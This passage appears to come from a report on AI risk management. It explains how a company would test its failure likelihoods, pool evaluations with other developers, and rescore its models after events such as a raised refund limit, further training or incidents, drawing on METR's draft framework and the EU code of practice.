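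The company can't test its likelihoods in this way. Four of the eight models on its original list have a mark of 4. If their 10% likelihood is right and evaluations find half of the failures, the company should expect to find one failure among them every five years. By then it will probably have replaced most of them. Finding nothing for several years would be consistent with a true likelihood of 1%, 10% or even more.

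Pooling results with other developers would help. If ten similar companies each made two random checks a year, together they would have an 86% chance of checking at least one faulty model and a 62% chance of finding a failure. They would need to agree on what counts as serious and test to the same standard.

Two checks a year can still be worthwhile for one company, because a single serious failure in a model that had passed every quick test would be a strong reason to re-examine how models are screened.

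### Events that should force rescoring

The ranking goes out of date whenever a model, its use or the evidence about it changes. Suppose the company raises the customer-service agent's refund limit from £50 to £500. If the potential loss rises in proportion, it goes from £15 million to £150 million, and the expected loss from £1.5 million to £15 million. The agent moves from seventh place to first without further training, so a trigger based on training compute would miss the change.

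| Event | What the company should reassess |
|---|---|
| Many more users, a sensitive new use or wider permissions | Impact |
| Further training, a changed reward or a new base model | Likelihood, followed by the automated test |
| A flaw discovered in a base model | Likelihood for every product that uses it |
| A serious incident, or a pattern of complaints | Impact and likelihood, and whether to evaluate immediately |
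| Evidence that an old test missed failures | Every model that passed the test |
| Six months without any of these events | All four gates |

Existing rules cover most of these events. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR offers as an illustration, not a recommendation, a developer runs lightweight tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or letting new teams use it. A material change to the model's abilities, behaviour or permissions leads to a full reassessment.

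The draft also requires the developer to fully reassess its most capable public models every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model about to become obsolete, but many customers may keep using the old model after the new one appears. The company should therefore use this exception only for models it is about to withdraw.

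The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires developers to take account of serious incidents and of what they learn from monitoring a model after release. Either can lead to a broader assessment or a full one. This evidence is especially useful for the 14 models that stopped at gate 1, because the company knows least about how likely those models are to fail.

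The company should rescore a model before a planned change takes effect. Simkin and colleagues give the example of an NVIDIA product whose intended use changes from transport to defence. Its score rises from 3 to 4, and the head of the business unit must approve the new version before its release. The customer-service agent should likewise keep its £50 limit until the company decides whether to evaluate it again.

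Some models will go years without such an event, but the evidence about them still weakens as new attacks and better tests appear. The company could raise a model's mark by one for each year since its last full evaluation, much as Customs took account of the time since a trader's last visit. After a year, the research model's likelihood would rise from 1% to 3% and its expected loss to £1.5 million, enough to take the hiring tool's place if nothing else had changed.

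Rescoring is of little use if the company has no evaluations left. If it carries out all eight in January, it can't respond when the refund limit rises in June. It could instead evaluate the first six models on its list early in the year and keep the other two evaluations for models that change. If nothing urgent happens by the autumn, it can use them on the customer-service agent and the hiring tool.
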